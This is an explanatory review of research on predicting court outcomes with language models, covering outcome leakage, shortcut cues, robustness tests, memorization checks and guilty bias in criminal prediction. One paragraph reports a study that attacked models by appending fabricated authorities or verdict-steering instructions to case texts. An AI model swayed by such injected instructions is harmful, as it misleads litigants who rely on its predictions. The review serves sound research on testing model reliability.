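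Many of the extracted passages were fragments. The study prints 25 from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, and 14 of them contain what look like running paragraph numbers, as in "family . 12 . on 15". The numbers were apparently still in the input more than three years after Santosh and colleagues warned about them. Their presence in the extracts does not show that they predict the outcome in the new dataset, since an extraction method can pick out irrelevant words even if the model relies on relevant ones. The rest of the text in the fragments is mostly punctuation and function words, which other researchers have studied separately in models trained on this court's cases.

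In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, the facts and relevant national law from recent judgments on freedom of expression and asked for a reasoned assessment and a decision. Early trials had shown that models remember well-known judgments, so the study used only cases published from April 2025 onward, though about half of these could still have been in the training data. The final evaluation covered 22 cases, and the Court had found a violation in 17 of them. GPT-5.4 got 17 or 18 right, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have got 17 right, and the model did lean toward that answer. With so few non-violations, the test can hardly distinguish a model that predicts well from one that always answers "violation".

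The written assessments were better than this suggests. They covered the steps of the Court's own test for Article 10 in nearly every case, even when the prompt did not describe them. They also cited 81% to 86% of the paragraphs in the facts that the Court had relied on, although they cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13. Three law students rated the assessments for thoroughness, but their ratings had almost no correlation with whether the decision was right (r = 0.08). The model's answer may also not have depended on the paragraphs it cited, and OpenAI does not disclose the model's full internal reasoning.

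Some of the errors do suggest a more lawyerly shortcut. GPT-5.4 tended to give too much weight to national courts' views. In *Tergek*, it relied in one assessment on a lower Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, although Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned that finding. Following a national court's view often gives the right result, but the Strasbourg judges have to reach their own conclusion.

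## Legal-BERT: how far predictions rest on punctuation and function words

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "had", hold a sentence together but carry little meaning of their own. Much of what Namazov and colleagues extracted from *Malayevy v. Russia* was function words and punctuation marks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had already claimed in *Knowledge is Power* (2022) that Legal-BERT decides human rights cases largely from such words. They published a revised version at the AAAI conference as *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* (2024). If they are right, a clerk's writing habits could change a predicted judgment, but their own tables support a much weaker claim.

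### Erasing one word at a time

The evidence comes from erasure attribution. One replaces a single word with a neutral mask marker and measures how far the model's score for an outcome falls. For a text D, a word dᵢ, the same text D′ with that word masked, and the model's score o for outcome y, the attribution score is:

F_y(dᵢ) = o_y(D) − o_y(D′)

If the score for a violation is 0.80 with the word "beaten" and 0.65 without it, the word's contribution is 0.15. Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because it resembles the legal question of whether the judgment would change if a fact were absent.

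They ranked the words and punctuation marks in each test case this way and kept only the top 5%. On task A, predicting which articles the Court found violated, Legal-BERT's F1 was 66.7 with the reduced texts, or 92.13% of its full-text F1 of 72.4. The most frequent items kept were "the", the full stop, "of", the comma and "to".

Function words and punctuation make up roughly half of ordinary English prose, so they would also make up roughly half of any 5% of the text picked at random. To show that the model prefers a word, its share of the top 5% must be divided by its share of the whole text. A ratio of 1 means the word appears in the top 5% as often as it would by chance. Chen and colleagues plot counts instead. They also report that the top words and the training texts have a common frequency distribution, which they take as a sign that the model absorbed a bias in the data, but a random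 selection would have the same distribution.

That is still a poor result for Legal-BERT, since a lawyer's selection would contain far fewer full stops. The model may rely no more on legal content than on other text, or it may rely more on legal content in a way that erasing single words can't detect. A case about unlawful detention may use "detained" or "detention" thirty times, and masking one of them leaves twenty-nine. If every word gets a score close to zero for this reason, the ranking is mostly noise.

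The 92.13% doesn't show that the prediction depends on function words either. In a case of average length, the top 5% is about 125 words. Even if half are function words, about sixty content words remain, and a few like "detention" or "school" can reveal the topic of a complaint, which alone helps a lot on task A. Running the model on only the function words would have tested the claim directly, but neither version of the study does this. The formula also uses the score for the correct outcome, so it selects words that push the model toward the right answer. This makes the 92.13% higher than it would be if the words were selected without knowing the answer.

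A full stop might also affect a prediction because it holds information about the surrounding text. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that language models often store information about the context in punctuation and function words, and that deleting these lowers performance. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) finds signs that in the early layers of GPT-2, a full stop holds information from the sentence before it. Neither study tested Legal-BERT, but if it does something similar, masking a full stop could damage what the model has stored about the preceding sentence, such as a description of a beating. The model would then be fragile, but it wouldn't be using punctuation as a shortcut.

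The most striking example in both versions involves an opening square bracket in a passage that refers to "[the first applicant]". Legal-BERT predicted no violation with the bracket in place, but when the bracket was masked, it predicted violations of at least five articles, including those on liberty, religion and freedom of expression. In a second example, masking one "the" changed the prediction from a violation of Article 3 alone to violations of Articles 3 and 5. Neither change is legally defensible. The study doesn't report the scores, so the predictions may already have been close to the threshold, and two examples can't show how often this happens.

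### The causal diagram

Chen and colleagues explain the problem using a diagram of four items: the legal content C, the non-legal content N, the text T and the outcome Y.

- C → Y: the legal content determines the outcome.
- C → T ← N: both kinds of content shape the text.
- C and N are correlated, because of grammar and writing habits.
- No arrow leads from N to Y.

In their example, Bob, a 47-year-old white man, robs Alice of her car. The robbery belongs to C, while Bob's age, sex and race belong to N, along with the function words in the description.

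A model sees only the text and has to work out how C, N and Y are related. There are 25 ways to connect three items with arrows without creating a loop, and the 2022 preprint treats each as something a model might learn. It counts 11 that can reduce the training error to zero. The outcome depends on legal content alone in only one of those 11.

An ordinary test set can't identify that one. The correlations in the training cases also hold in the test cases, so all 11 can score equally well. Telling them apart requires changing N while keeping C the same.

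The diagram leaves out two arrows that matter in real data. Outcome leakage, as in the Strasbourg judgments, requires an arrow from Y to N. There is also an arrow from N to Y if some judges punish men more harshly than women for the same robbery, although the preprint argues that the link from facts to judgments must be stable because all judges have to follow the rules.

### Eight small changes

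To change N alone, Chen and colleagues asked legal experts which edits would leave a judgment unaffected, always or in most circumstances. They chose eight edits and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same after each one. They call this share the "certified ratio", though it is only a count and carries no guarantee. Unchanged predictions count even when they are wrong, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 100%.

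The preprint reports these percentages of changed predictions for Legal-BERT. In Task B, the model predicts which articles the applicant invoked. The last column covers a different task, sorting clauses from American contracts into 100 categories.

| Edit | Task A | Task B | Contract clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask a function word | 0.22 | 0.31 | 5.19 |
| Mask any single word | 0.34 | 0.47 | 11.27 |
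| Remove a paragraph number | 0.21 | 0.33 | – |
| Remove the dot after the number | 0.17 | 0.19 | – |
| Mask a punctuation mark | 0.18 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| Mask an auxiliary verb | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.52 |
| Mask "a", "an" or "the" before a noun | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1.56 |
| Mask a preposition | 0.22 | 0.32 | 5.12 |

On human rights cases, then, these edits changed about two to five predictions in 1,000. The bracket example is real but very unusual.

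The text around the table gives a different impression. According to the preprint, irrelevant changes alter at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but the preprint's results for that model don't include this number. The 2024 version says "at most 11.27%", which is the figure for masking any single word in a contract clause. That edit can remove the evidence, and Chen and colleagues point out that a person might also fail to recognize an agriculture clause without the word "vegetables". The 5.19% for function words is harder to justify, although one word matters more in a contract clause than in a case, which is much longer.

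Longformer, which accepts longer texts than BERT, gives better evidence of fragility than Legal-BERT does. It changed 8.54% of its task A predictions when one function word was missing and 18.11% when any one word was missing. Some other figures look unreliable. For BigBird, also built for long texts, the preprint reports that 83.35% of task A predictions stayed the same under single-word masking. The 2024 version reports 96.1%, but its whole BigBird row for that edit repeats the row for function words. On contract clauses with a masked auxiliary verb, three models score exactly 70% or 90%, which suggests that the test used very few examples.

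Legal-BERT could still be using shortcuts even though its predictions are stable, because a cue that appears throughout a text, such as paragraph numbers or the word "detention", is still there after one instance is removed. Removing one paragraph number changed about 0.2% of Legal-BERT's task A predictions. When Santosh and colleagues removed all the numbers, on a different task and dataset, their model did about as well as chance.

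Treating a whole class of words as legally empty is also risky. The experts exempted "of", which can indicate ownership, and "for", which can indicate purpose. *LexFlip* (2026) tests whether automatic measures detect changes in legal meaning. One such change replaces the French "doit" (must) with "peut" (may), both short, common verbs, and turns a duty into an option.

### Causality-aware attention

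The proposed remedy is meant to keep legal and non-legal words from mixing inside the model. Software first extracts who did what to whom from each sentence, for example that the first applicant "had received" a supplement. It merges expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "she" and "the first applicant", and drops repetitions. The result is a graph of words, represented by a table A in which the entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are linked and 0 if they aren't.

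The links then adjust attention, the mechanism by which a BERT-type model combines information from different words. Each layer computes a score Sᵢⱼ for every pair of words and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weightᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ)

Word i then receives a weighted average of information from all the words. Chen and colleagues replace the scores, before the softmax, with

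S′ = αS + (1 − α)(S ⊙ A)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and α lies between 0 and 1. A linked pair keeps its score, and an unlinked pair has its score multiplied by α. At α = 0, every unlinked pair gets a score of zero.

A score of zero doesn't block attention, because exp(0) is 1. Suppose a word has one linked neighbor with a score of 2 and two unlinked neighbors with scores of 1 and −3. Ordinary attention gives them weights of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. With α = 0, both unlinked scores become zero and the weights are 79%, 11% and 11%, so the last neighbor gets about twenty times as much attention as before. The effect is worse in a long passage. With 10 linked words at a score of 2 and 500 unlinked words at zero, the unlinked words together get 87% of the attention. To block a word, one has to set its score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero.

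The advice on choosing α also seems backwards. Chen and colleagues recommend a higher α when the extraction software is more accurate, but α = 1 leaves the original scores unchanged, so a higher α means less use of the graph.

On task A, the reported micro-F1 (which pools all decisions, so common articles count more) rose from 72.3 to 73.8, and macro-F1 rose from 66.0 to 68.5. Both measures rose by 0.8 points on task B. The gains stated in the paper's text for task A, 3.8% and 4.5%, don't match the table, which shows increases of 1.5 and 2.5 points, or 2.1% and 3.8% in relative terms. On human rights cases, the share of predictions that changed under the eight edits fell by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

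It is doubtful that the new attention produced these gains. The system also feeds the extracted graph, written out as text, into a second Legal-BERT encoder. A version without the new attention should still have that second input, but its scores in the 2024 paper are identical to plain Legal-BERT's on all six measures, so the second input was apparently removed too. The preprint has a more useful comparison with a method that mixes the graph text into the input and leaves attention unchanged. That method reached 73.4 micro-F1 on task A, which is most of the gain, and 76.7 macro-F1 on task B, above the attention method's 76.0.

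Chen and colleagues also report that content words moved up among the most influential words. Their plots include "detention" and "search", which could well matter legally, but also "Ankara" and "Vilnius", which mainly indicate which state is accused.

### Small changes and larger models

Spelling errors in legal questions have mixed effects on larger models. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) inserted random characters into law exam questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 74% in English but fell four points from 51% in German. Replacing words with similar ones lowered accuracy more, but in law a similar word can change the right answer. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 exam questions.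 Three small OpenAI models generally lost accuracy, and their ranking changed. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to five points, and Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusions.

Rephrasing the question had a larger effect in *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on whether an insurance policy covered a loss, using nine phrasings for each of 138 scenarios. All nine phrasings got the same judgment in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. GPT-4 was the most consistent, giving the same judgment for at least eight phrasings in 68 scenarios. Some phrasings were hard even for people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, and the models were old, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

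Added text can also change a model's predictions. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate attacks by appending fabricated authorities, or instructions to reach a certain verdict, to Chinese criminal cases. GPT-5.2 named the same set of statutes as before in only 5.7% of them. This measure is strict, since one added or missing statute counts as a change. The published rates also imply that GPT-5.2 named exactly the right statutes in only about 2% of cases before the attack. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), by contrast, emotional stories had almost no effect on eight language models applying explicit rules, apart from small deviations in highly emotional legal settings.

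A model that ignores the text would do well on a test of stability alone, so *Which Changes Matter?* also includes edits that should alter the result, such as making an act negligent instead of intentional. *NitiBench+* (2026) makes a similar comparison with real amendments to Thai statutes. It gave 13 models the current text of a law in place of the version that applied to the case. The average score fell by 0.45 points when the amendment had changed the rule, but did not fall when it had changed only the wording. On the same scale, answers that agreed with the court averaged about five.

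This is good evidence that these models follow the rule more than its phrasing, but an average can hide changes that cancel out. *perturber* (2026) found that swapping easily confused words in non-legal multiple-choice questions left accuracy almost unchanged, even though about fifty answers changed in each model. Similar changes in legal predictions could harm individual litigants even if average accuracy stayed the same.

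## British employment claims: wording that gives away the result

The layout of the Strasbourg judgments revealed the outcome even though no sentence mentioned it. In British employment decisions, the wording of the facts can also reveal it. A summary may include the fact that the tribunal struck out a claim, or say that the claimant "failed to establish" an allegation, a phrase judges use once they have decided against someone. Both are outcome leakage because nobody could have written them before the decision.

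Watson and colleagues measured how much such wording helps a model. Their dataset has 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the employment tribunals, which hear disputes over matters such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. A decision covers 2.5 claims on average, and each claim has its own outcome because an employee may win one and lose another.

### From judgment to summary

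The parties' original claim forms were not available, so the facts came from summaries of about 80 words on average, which GPT-4 extracted from the judgments for *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024). The instructions to GPT-4 were meant to keep the outcome out of the facts, but Xie and colleagues warned that judges know the result when they write, and that their tone might reveal it to both models and human experts. For the new study, DeepSeek added a description of each claim, such as "discrimination due to age". The models received the description and the facts, and had to answer win, loss or other.

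A language model also extracted the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims from the judgments. A human expert did so for the 1,128 test claims, using the full judgments. The label "loss" includes claims that the employee withdrew or settled. Employees who settle often get paid, so a predicted "loss" could mislead someone who wants advice from such a model.

Two doctoral students specializing in employment law then read the test claims, seeing only what the models saw, and predicted each outcome and marked whether the text gave it away. At least one of them found a leak in 289 claims (25.6%), although the summaries were meant to leave outcomes out. The real share is probably higher, because under the study's written guidelines the students were to mark a leak only when the text explicitly stated the outcome. The study nevertheless describes the remaining claims as free of both explicit and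 implicit leaks.

### Counting three-word phrases

The simplest models in the study represent a text by the phrases in it, weighted by TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the weight of phrase t in text d is

weight(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / n(t))

where tf(t, d) is the number of times the phrase occurs in the text, N is the number of texts, and n(t) is the number of texts that contain the phrase. A phrase that occurs once in a text and appears in 1% of all texts gets a weight of ln 100, or 4.6. If it appeared in half of all texts, its weight would be only 0.7. A linear classifier learns a coefficient for each phrase and outcome, multiplies it by the phrase's weight, and adds up the results. Nothing else enters the score, so anyone can look up which phrases matter most.

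Watson and colleagues tried single words, pairs and trigrams (runs of three words), and kept the 5,000 most frequent in each version. Trigrams worked best. One reason to expect this is that "the claimant was dismissed" describes how most unfair dismissal disputes begin, while "the claim was dismissed" describes how many end. The sentences share almost all their words, but only the second contains the trigram "claim was dismissed".

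Another model used a small neural network, with its weights left unchanged, to turn each text into a list of numbers for a linear classifier. The best trained classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.623. DeepSeek, which the researchers only prompted, scored 0.54 with five worked examples and 0.47 without any, and the two students scored about 0.51. (The study says that every model beat the students, but its own figure for DeepSeek without examples contradicts this.)

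All but one of the standard classifiers did better on the leaking claims than on the clean ones. The exception, the single-word model, scored 0.01 lower on the leaking claims. This is some evidence that the leaking claims weren't simply easier to predict, because the single-word model should then have done better on them too. They could have been easier if, for instance, many were claims that the tribunal struck out for lateness, which might be both easy to predict and likely to leak. The evidence is limited because it comes from only one model.

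### Enough alone, but hardly missed

To find out which phrases were responsible, Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek sort the 5,000 trigrams into explicit leaks, implicit leaks and harmless phrases, without showing it the outcomes or the classifier's coefficients. It flagged 200 as leaks, or 4%. In the trained classifier, the flagged phrases were more likely than others to have very large coefficients. "Claimant failed to", for example, was a strong sign of a loss. The researchers then ran three experiments on the trigram model:

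| Condition | What it tests | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | (comparison) | 62.27 |
| Train on the 200 flagged phrases only | Are they enough to predict outcomes? | 56.07 |
| Train on everything, remove the 200 at test time | Does the trained model rely on them? | 60.85 |
| Remove the 200 before training | Can other phrases replace them? | 61.62 |

A program that always predicted "loss" would score about 22. The full model scores 40 points higher, and using only the 200 flagged phrases gives a gain of 34 points, or 85% as much. But removing those phrases lowers the full model's score by only 1.4 points, or 0.65 after retraining.

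The results are compatible because a summary can contain more than one clue to the outcome. Suppose a summary says that the claimant failed to attend two hearings and sent no documents. "Claimant failed to" and "sent no documents" both point to a loss. Either phrase is enough for a model to get the claim right, so it can do without the first if it has the second. The experiments are therefore good evidence that leaking phrases can produce a respectable score, and that this classifier would have scored about as well without the ones on the list. They don't support a stronger claim in either direction. In particular, the score of 56.07 does not mean that 85% of the full model's performance came from leaks.

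The small differences also call for some caution. If accuracy fell by as much as macro-F1 did, the 1.42-point fall would mean about 16 more wrong predictions out of 1,128 claims, and the 0.65-point fall about seven more.

Watson and colleagues conclude that models can still extract genuine legal signals once the leaks are gone, but it isn't clear that they removed all the leaks. "The claimant failed to establish" contains three overlapping trigrams, and if DeepSeek flagged only "claimant failed to", the classifier may still be able to use "failed to establish". If only 5% of the 4,800 unflagged phrases were leaks, 240 leaks would remain, more than the researchers removed. It would also have helped to remove 200 unflagged phrases of similar frequency as a control. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a loss of 1.4 points is large or small for removing any 200 phrases.

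### Doubtful flags

The list of 200 phrases is the weakest part of the study. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each classified 30 trigrams, ten from each of DeepSeek's categories, without seeing DeepSeek's labels. They agreed on 73% of the trigrams. DeepSeek's labels matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%.

Those figures are worse than they sound, because DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 phrases. A reviewer who called every phrase a leak without reading it would also have matched DeepSeek on 67%, and tossing a coin for each phrase would give 50% on average. Watson and colleagues reply that the experiments need a list that catches many strong cues, not a perfect one. That is reasonable for the 56.07 if it is treated as a rough figure. It is less convincing for the retrained model, whose result depends on how many leaks the list missed, because the reviewers saw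 only ten of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek had classed as harmless.

Some flagged phrases may not be leaks. The classifier treats "unauthorised deduction from" as a strong sign of a win, but the phrase is part of the name of a common type of wage claim. The employee's lawyer knows the type of claim from the start, and if wage claims succeed more often than discrimination claims, a forecast should take that into account. A judge, however, may not use that success rate as a reason to award unpaid wages. "Sought to amend" describes a step a party can take long before the decision. "Respondents failed to" might continue with "respond to the claim", which can be a legal reason for the employee to win by default.

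The score of 56.07 also suggests that the list contains more than leaks. A program that read the outcome correctly from all 289 leaking claims and tossed a coin between win and loss for the other 839 would have a macro-F1 of about 53, if both groups had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. The 200 phrases did better than that, although they can hardly have revealed the outcome of every leaking claim. So they must have helped with claims in which neither student saw a leak. Some of that help may come from hints that the students missed or were not told to look for, and some from the type of claim.

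### The students' score

The classifier that used only 200 phrases also beat the two students, 0.56 to 0.51. This is weaker evidence about legal skill than it seems, because the classifier had learned from 32,030 labelled claims how often each kind of claim ends in each way. The students relied on their general knowledge, and the guidelines expected them to spend a minute and a half on each claim.

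Using macro-F1 probably lowered the students' score too, because a third of it depends on "other". That class covers interim results, such as an order to send more evidence, and a short summary gives little sign of those. In the 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, which predicted one outcome per case from the same kind of summary, two experts got none of the "other" cases right. If the students in the new study had also scored zero on that class, their 0.51 would mean an average F1 of about 0.77 on wins and losses, close to the 2024 experts' average of 0.76.

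In 2024 the experts outperformed the best model, a fine-tuned T5, with an F1 score (weighted by class size) of 0.67 against 0.56. When the researchers counted partial wins as wins, the experts scored 0.81 and T5 scored 0.71. On the cases the experts had marked as hard to predict, T5 scored slightly higher than they did, at 0.48 against 0.45.

Leaks should also make a claim easier for people to predict. A student who reads that the tribunal struck out a claim will answer "loss", and both students had just been asked to look for such statements. Watson and colleagues do not report the students' scores separately for claims with and without leaks, so it is unknown whether the models' lead over them is larger or smaller without a leak. Even that comparison would not show whether a leaking claim would be easy without its leak, because people use leaks too. It would be more informative to delete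 the giveaway sentence from each of the 289 claims and have new readers and the same models predict the results.

### Documents written before the judgment

The cleanest remedy is to use texts that predate the decision. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) reserves the term "forecasting" for predictions from such texts. It divides the classification of decided cases into outcome identification, which finds the result in a text that states it, and outcome-based categorization, which sorts cases by result using parts of the judgment that don't state it. The employment study set out to do outcome-based categorization, but for some of the 289 leaking claims it did only outcome identification.

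In *If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023), Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on legal judgment prediction and found only 12 with data suitable for forecasting, seven of which used text. The 12 report accuracies between 56% and 79%, while many of the others report over 90%. Medvedeva and McBride argue that the facts in a judgment are a poor substitute for what a lawyer knows at the start of a case, even if the judge is scrupulously fair. Witnesses change their accounts, each side adjusts its story to the other's, and the court writes down only the facts that matter under the rule it has decided to apply.

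When the European Court of Human Rights asks a government to respond to an application, it publishes its questions with a summary of the applicant's account, often years before the judgment. This allows a direct comparison between early and later descriptions of the same case. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021) trained the same three models once on these early documents and once on the facts sections of the eventual decisions, using the same cases both times. The table lists the macro-F1 with the later text first, then with the early document.

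| Year of decision | Linear classifier | Hierarchical BERT | Legal-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.58 |
| 2017 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.64 |
| 2018 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.64 |
| 2019 | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| 2020 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

Except in 2020, every model did much worse on the early documents. The two neural models also lost their advantage over the linear one, so whatever had given them that advantage was mostly specific to texts written after the decision. The later texts were slightly longer, but when Medvedeva and colleagues trimmed them to the length of the early ones, the linear classifier's scores hardly fell. Its 100 most heavily weighted phrases averaged 2.5 words for the later texts and 1.4 words for the early ones. As with the tribunal trigrams, fixed phrases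 were more useful in texts written by people who knew the result.

Leakage doesn't explain the whole difference. The early document gives only the applicant's side, so a model that uses it also lacks the government's evidence. The "no violation" class again included inadmissible complaints, so drafting artefacts may have raised the scores on the later texts.

Hierarchical BERT recognized 93% of the violations decided in 2019 from the later texts, but 38% of those decided in 2020. Medvedeva and colleagues left the drop unexplained. One would expect it if a drafting habit had changed and a shortcut had stopped working, but they found nothing unusual when they compared the length, vocabulary and format of the texts and the mix of states.

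### From evidence to facts

Early summaries of this kind don't exist for most courts. *Legal Fact Prediction* instead uses the lists of evidence in 657 Chinese civil cases to get closer to what the parties know before trial. A language model predicts from these lists the facts the court will find, then classifies each of the plaintiff's claims as fully supported, partly supported or rejected. Always choosing the most common answer would be right for 38.7% of the claims.

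| Input | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 50.7% | 50.8% |
| Evidence and predicted facts | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| Facts found by the court | 55.8% | 56.4% |

Averaged over the four general-purpose models in the study, accuracy was 3.7 points lower with the evidence than with the court's facts, and predicting the facts first recovered 1.4 of those points. The gap was much smaller than at the Strasbourg court. One likely reason is that nobody had trained these models on the court's facts sections, so they could not have learned which phrases go with which result. Another is that the researchers took the evidence lists from the published judgments, where the court had already decided how to describe each item. Real evidence would probably be harder to work with.

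Evidence lists also create a shortcut, even when no information leaks from the judgment. When both sides had submitted evidence, the models tended to favor the side whose evidence was listed last, although the order has no legal meaning. Claude predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff in 1.8% of these cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and in 18.4% when the defendant's did. The actual rate was 17.2%.

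### Cases the model has already seen

Deleting phrases from the input doesn't stop a large language model from using what it memorized about a case during training, whether from the judgment or from a news report. The tribunal summaries come from public decisions from 2011 to 2023, so DeepSeek's training text could have included some of them. DeepSeek scored 0.47 and 0.54, well below the scores of a phrase-counting classifier, which suggests that memorization didn't help it much.

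One test for memorization compares a model's performance on cases from before and after its training data ends. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) used this method on programming problems, and legal researchers have since adopted it. *VERDICT* (2026), for example, uses Chinese criminal cases decided after January 1, 2025, which the models in that study could not have seen. The case descriptions still come from published judgments, though, so their wording can give away the result even when a model has not memorized the case.

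The comparison only works if the model can predict outcomes at all. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked two Qwen models for the probability that the petitioner would win in American federal cases, and told them to use only what was known before the decision. The score for each case was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a program that always answered 50% would score 0.75. The models scored 0.757 and 0.675 on 100 cases from the period covered by their training data, and 0.707 and 0.647 on 90 later cases. Because three of these four scores are below 0.75, the higher scores on the older cases are little evidence that the models benefited from memory. There is stronger evidence in the models' factual statements, about 2% of which relied on information from after the decision in the older cases, and none in the later cases.

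*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found no sign that models were more accurate on court decisions they could have seen in training. Only two of its models had training data that ended early enough for a clean comparison, so this result doesn't rule out memorization.

Another test, in Arvin's *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025), checks whether models answer by recognizing the case. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American judgments that each cite an earlier case. The model chooses from five options what the earlier case decided. Arvin had a language model replace every case name and citation with an invented one, which should lower the accuracy of a model that relied on recognition.

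*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) repeated this test with seven current models on 406 passages, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. Given only the citation, the models still chose correctly 42% to 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74.4% from the citation alone and 85.5% from the passage with invented names. As with the leaking tribunal phrases, the models could often answer by recognizing the case but rarely needed to. The test can't rule out that a model recognized a famous case from its facts despite the invented names.

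A third method tests whether a model has memorized the exact wording of a text. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) applies to a benchmark of tax cases a quiz in which the model must pick the original text from several versions. A model that does so much more often than chance has probably seen the original. Because models sometimes prefer a certain position in the list, a control quiz offers only reworded versions and "none of the above". The paper also introduces new synthetic tax cases, which no model could have memorized.

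Medvedeva and McBride recommend collecting documents from pending cases and waiting for the courts to decide them, which prevents both leakage and memorization. Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues (2020) had already put such a system online for the Strasbourg court. The system, *JURI SAYS*, publishes forecasts for pending applications and later shows them next to the Court's decisions. Medvedeva and McBride give its accuracy as 75%, and the 2021 study, with a similar but smaller dataset, reached 65% to 68%.

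## Criminal cases: guilt as the default answer, and models built around legal elements

Using only documents written before the judgment prevents outcome leakage, but in a criminal case the main such document is the indictment, which a prosecutor wrote to obtain a conviction. The facts in published criminal judgments often follow the prosecution's account too. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that models trained on such texts learn to treat that account as true, which they call "guilty bias". The labels reinforce this bias, because the usual datasets contain almost only convictions.

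### Why convicting everyone scores well

A hypothetical court decides 1,000 criminal cases, convicting 990 defendants and acquitting 10. One program predicts "guilty" every time, regardless of the facts. Another uses the facts and correctly predicts 8 of the 10 acquittals, but it also wrongly predicts acquittal for 20 of the guilty defendants.

| | Always convicts | Considers the facts |
|---|---|---|
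| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| F1 for guilty | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| F1 for innocent | 0 | 0.42 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The program that always convicts scores higher on accuracy, while the other one scores higher on macro-F1. Training, like accuracy, favors always convicting, because an error on one of the 10 innocent defendants adds very little to the average penalty.

Macro-F1 helps only if the test set includes acquittals. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared six earlier Chinese datasets and found that none had a label for innocence, because all the cases had ended in convictions. Macro-F1 on such data is an average over charges like theft and fraud, so it can't penalize a model for never acquitting. A classifier trained on the data cannot output "innocent". DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal language model that writes its answers as text, could do so, but on a test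 set with added innocent cases, it was right in 61.07% of the guilty cases and none of the innocent ones.

A defense lawyer predicting a verdict should take a high conviction rate into account, but a judge must not rely on that rate to decide a case, because under the presumption of innocence a charge is not evidence of guilt.

### Acquittals made from convictions

To get innocent cases, Zhang and colleagues took three Chinese datasets and had a language model rewrite half of the cases in each. It inserted a reason for acquittal at one of the three steps that criminal courts follow in countries such as Germany and Japan:

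- Offense: does the conduct meet the definition of the crime? In an illegal logging case, for example, the model reduced the amount of timber to 3 cubic meters, below the legal threshold of 10.
- Unlawfulness: was the conduct justified, for example by self-defense?
- Culpability: can the defendant be held responsible, given their age or mental health?

Five legal annotators checked samples of the rewritten cases and corrected them. Qwen2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, got 30% of the test cases right when asked directly for the verdict. After fine-tuning on 1,120 cases with a separate question for each step, it got 87% right. It did better on innocent cases than on guilty ones, partly because guilty cases also required choosing the right charge from 112.

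Rewriting can introduce a new shortcut, as the crowd workers did when they wrote "never" to contradict a sentence. In one of Jeong and Lee's examples, a man chokes his wife to keep her from jumping off a building, continues until she stops reacting, and then locks her in. A model could learn to acquit whenever a story contains an implausible excuse like this.

A newer Qwen model fine-tuned on these data convicted 82.9% of the innocent defendants when tested on real Korean cases. The paper attributes this to overfitting to artificial signs of innocence. But the model also acquitted 50.1% of the guilty defendants, so it was more likely to convict an innocent person than a guilty one. Such overfitting would explain the wrongful convictions but not the wrongful acquittals. The change from Chinese to Korean cases may simply have disrupted the model.

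### A defense lawyer at every step

OBJECTION, the system that Jeong and Lee propose, requires no training. A single language model plays both judge and defense lawyer, using different prompts, and goes through the same three steps:

1. For the offense step only, the model first extracts who acted, against whom or what, what they did, and with what state of mind.
2. The judge gives a preliminary answer for the current step.
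3. The lawyer looks for reasonable doubt about that answer and quotes the facts in support. It may only raise points that belong to the current step, so it can't bring up insanity during the offense step. It may also answer "No Objection".
4. The judge decides again and may accept only those defense points that fit the facts. At this stage the prompt presents the judge's own preliminary answer as the prosecution's.

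If the judge finds for the defendant at any step, the process ends with an acquittal.

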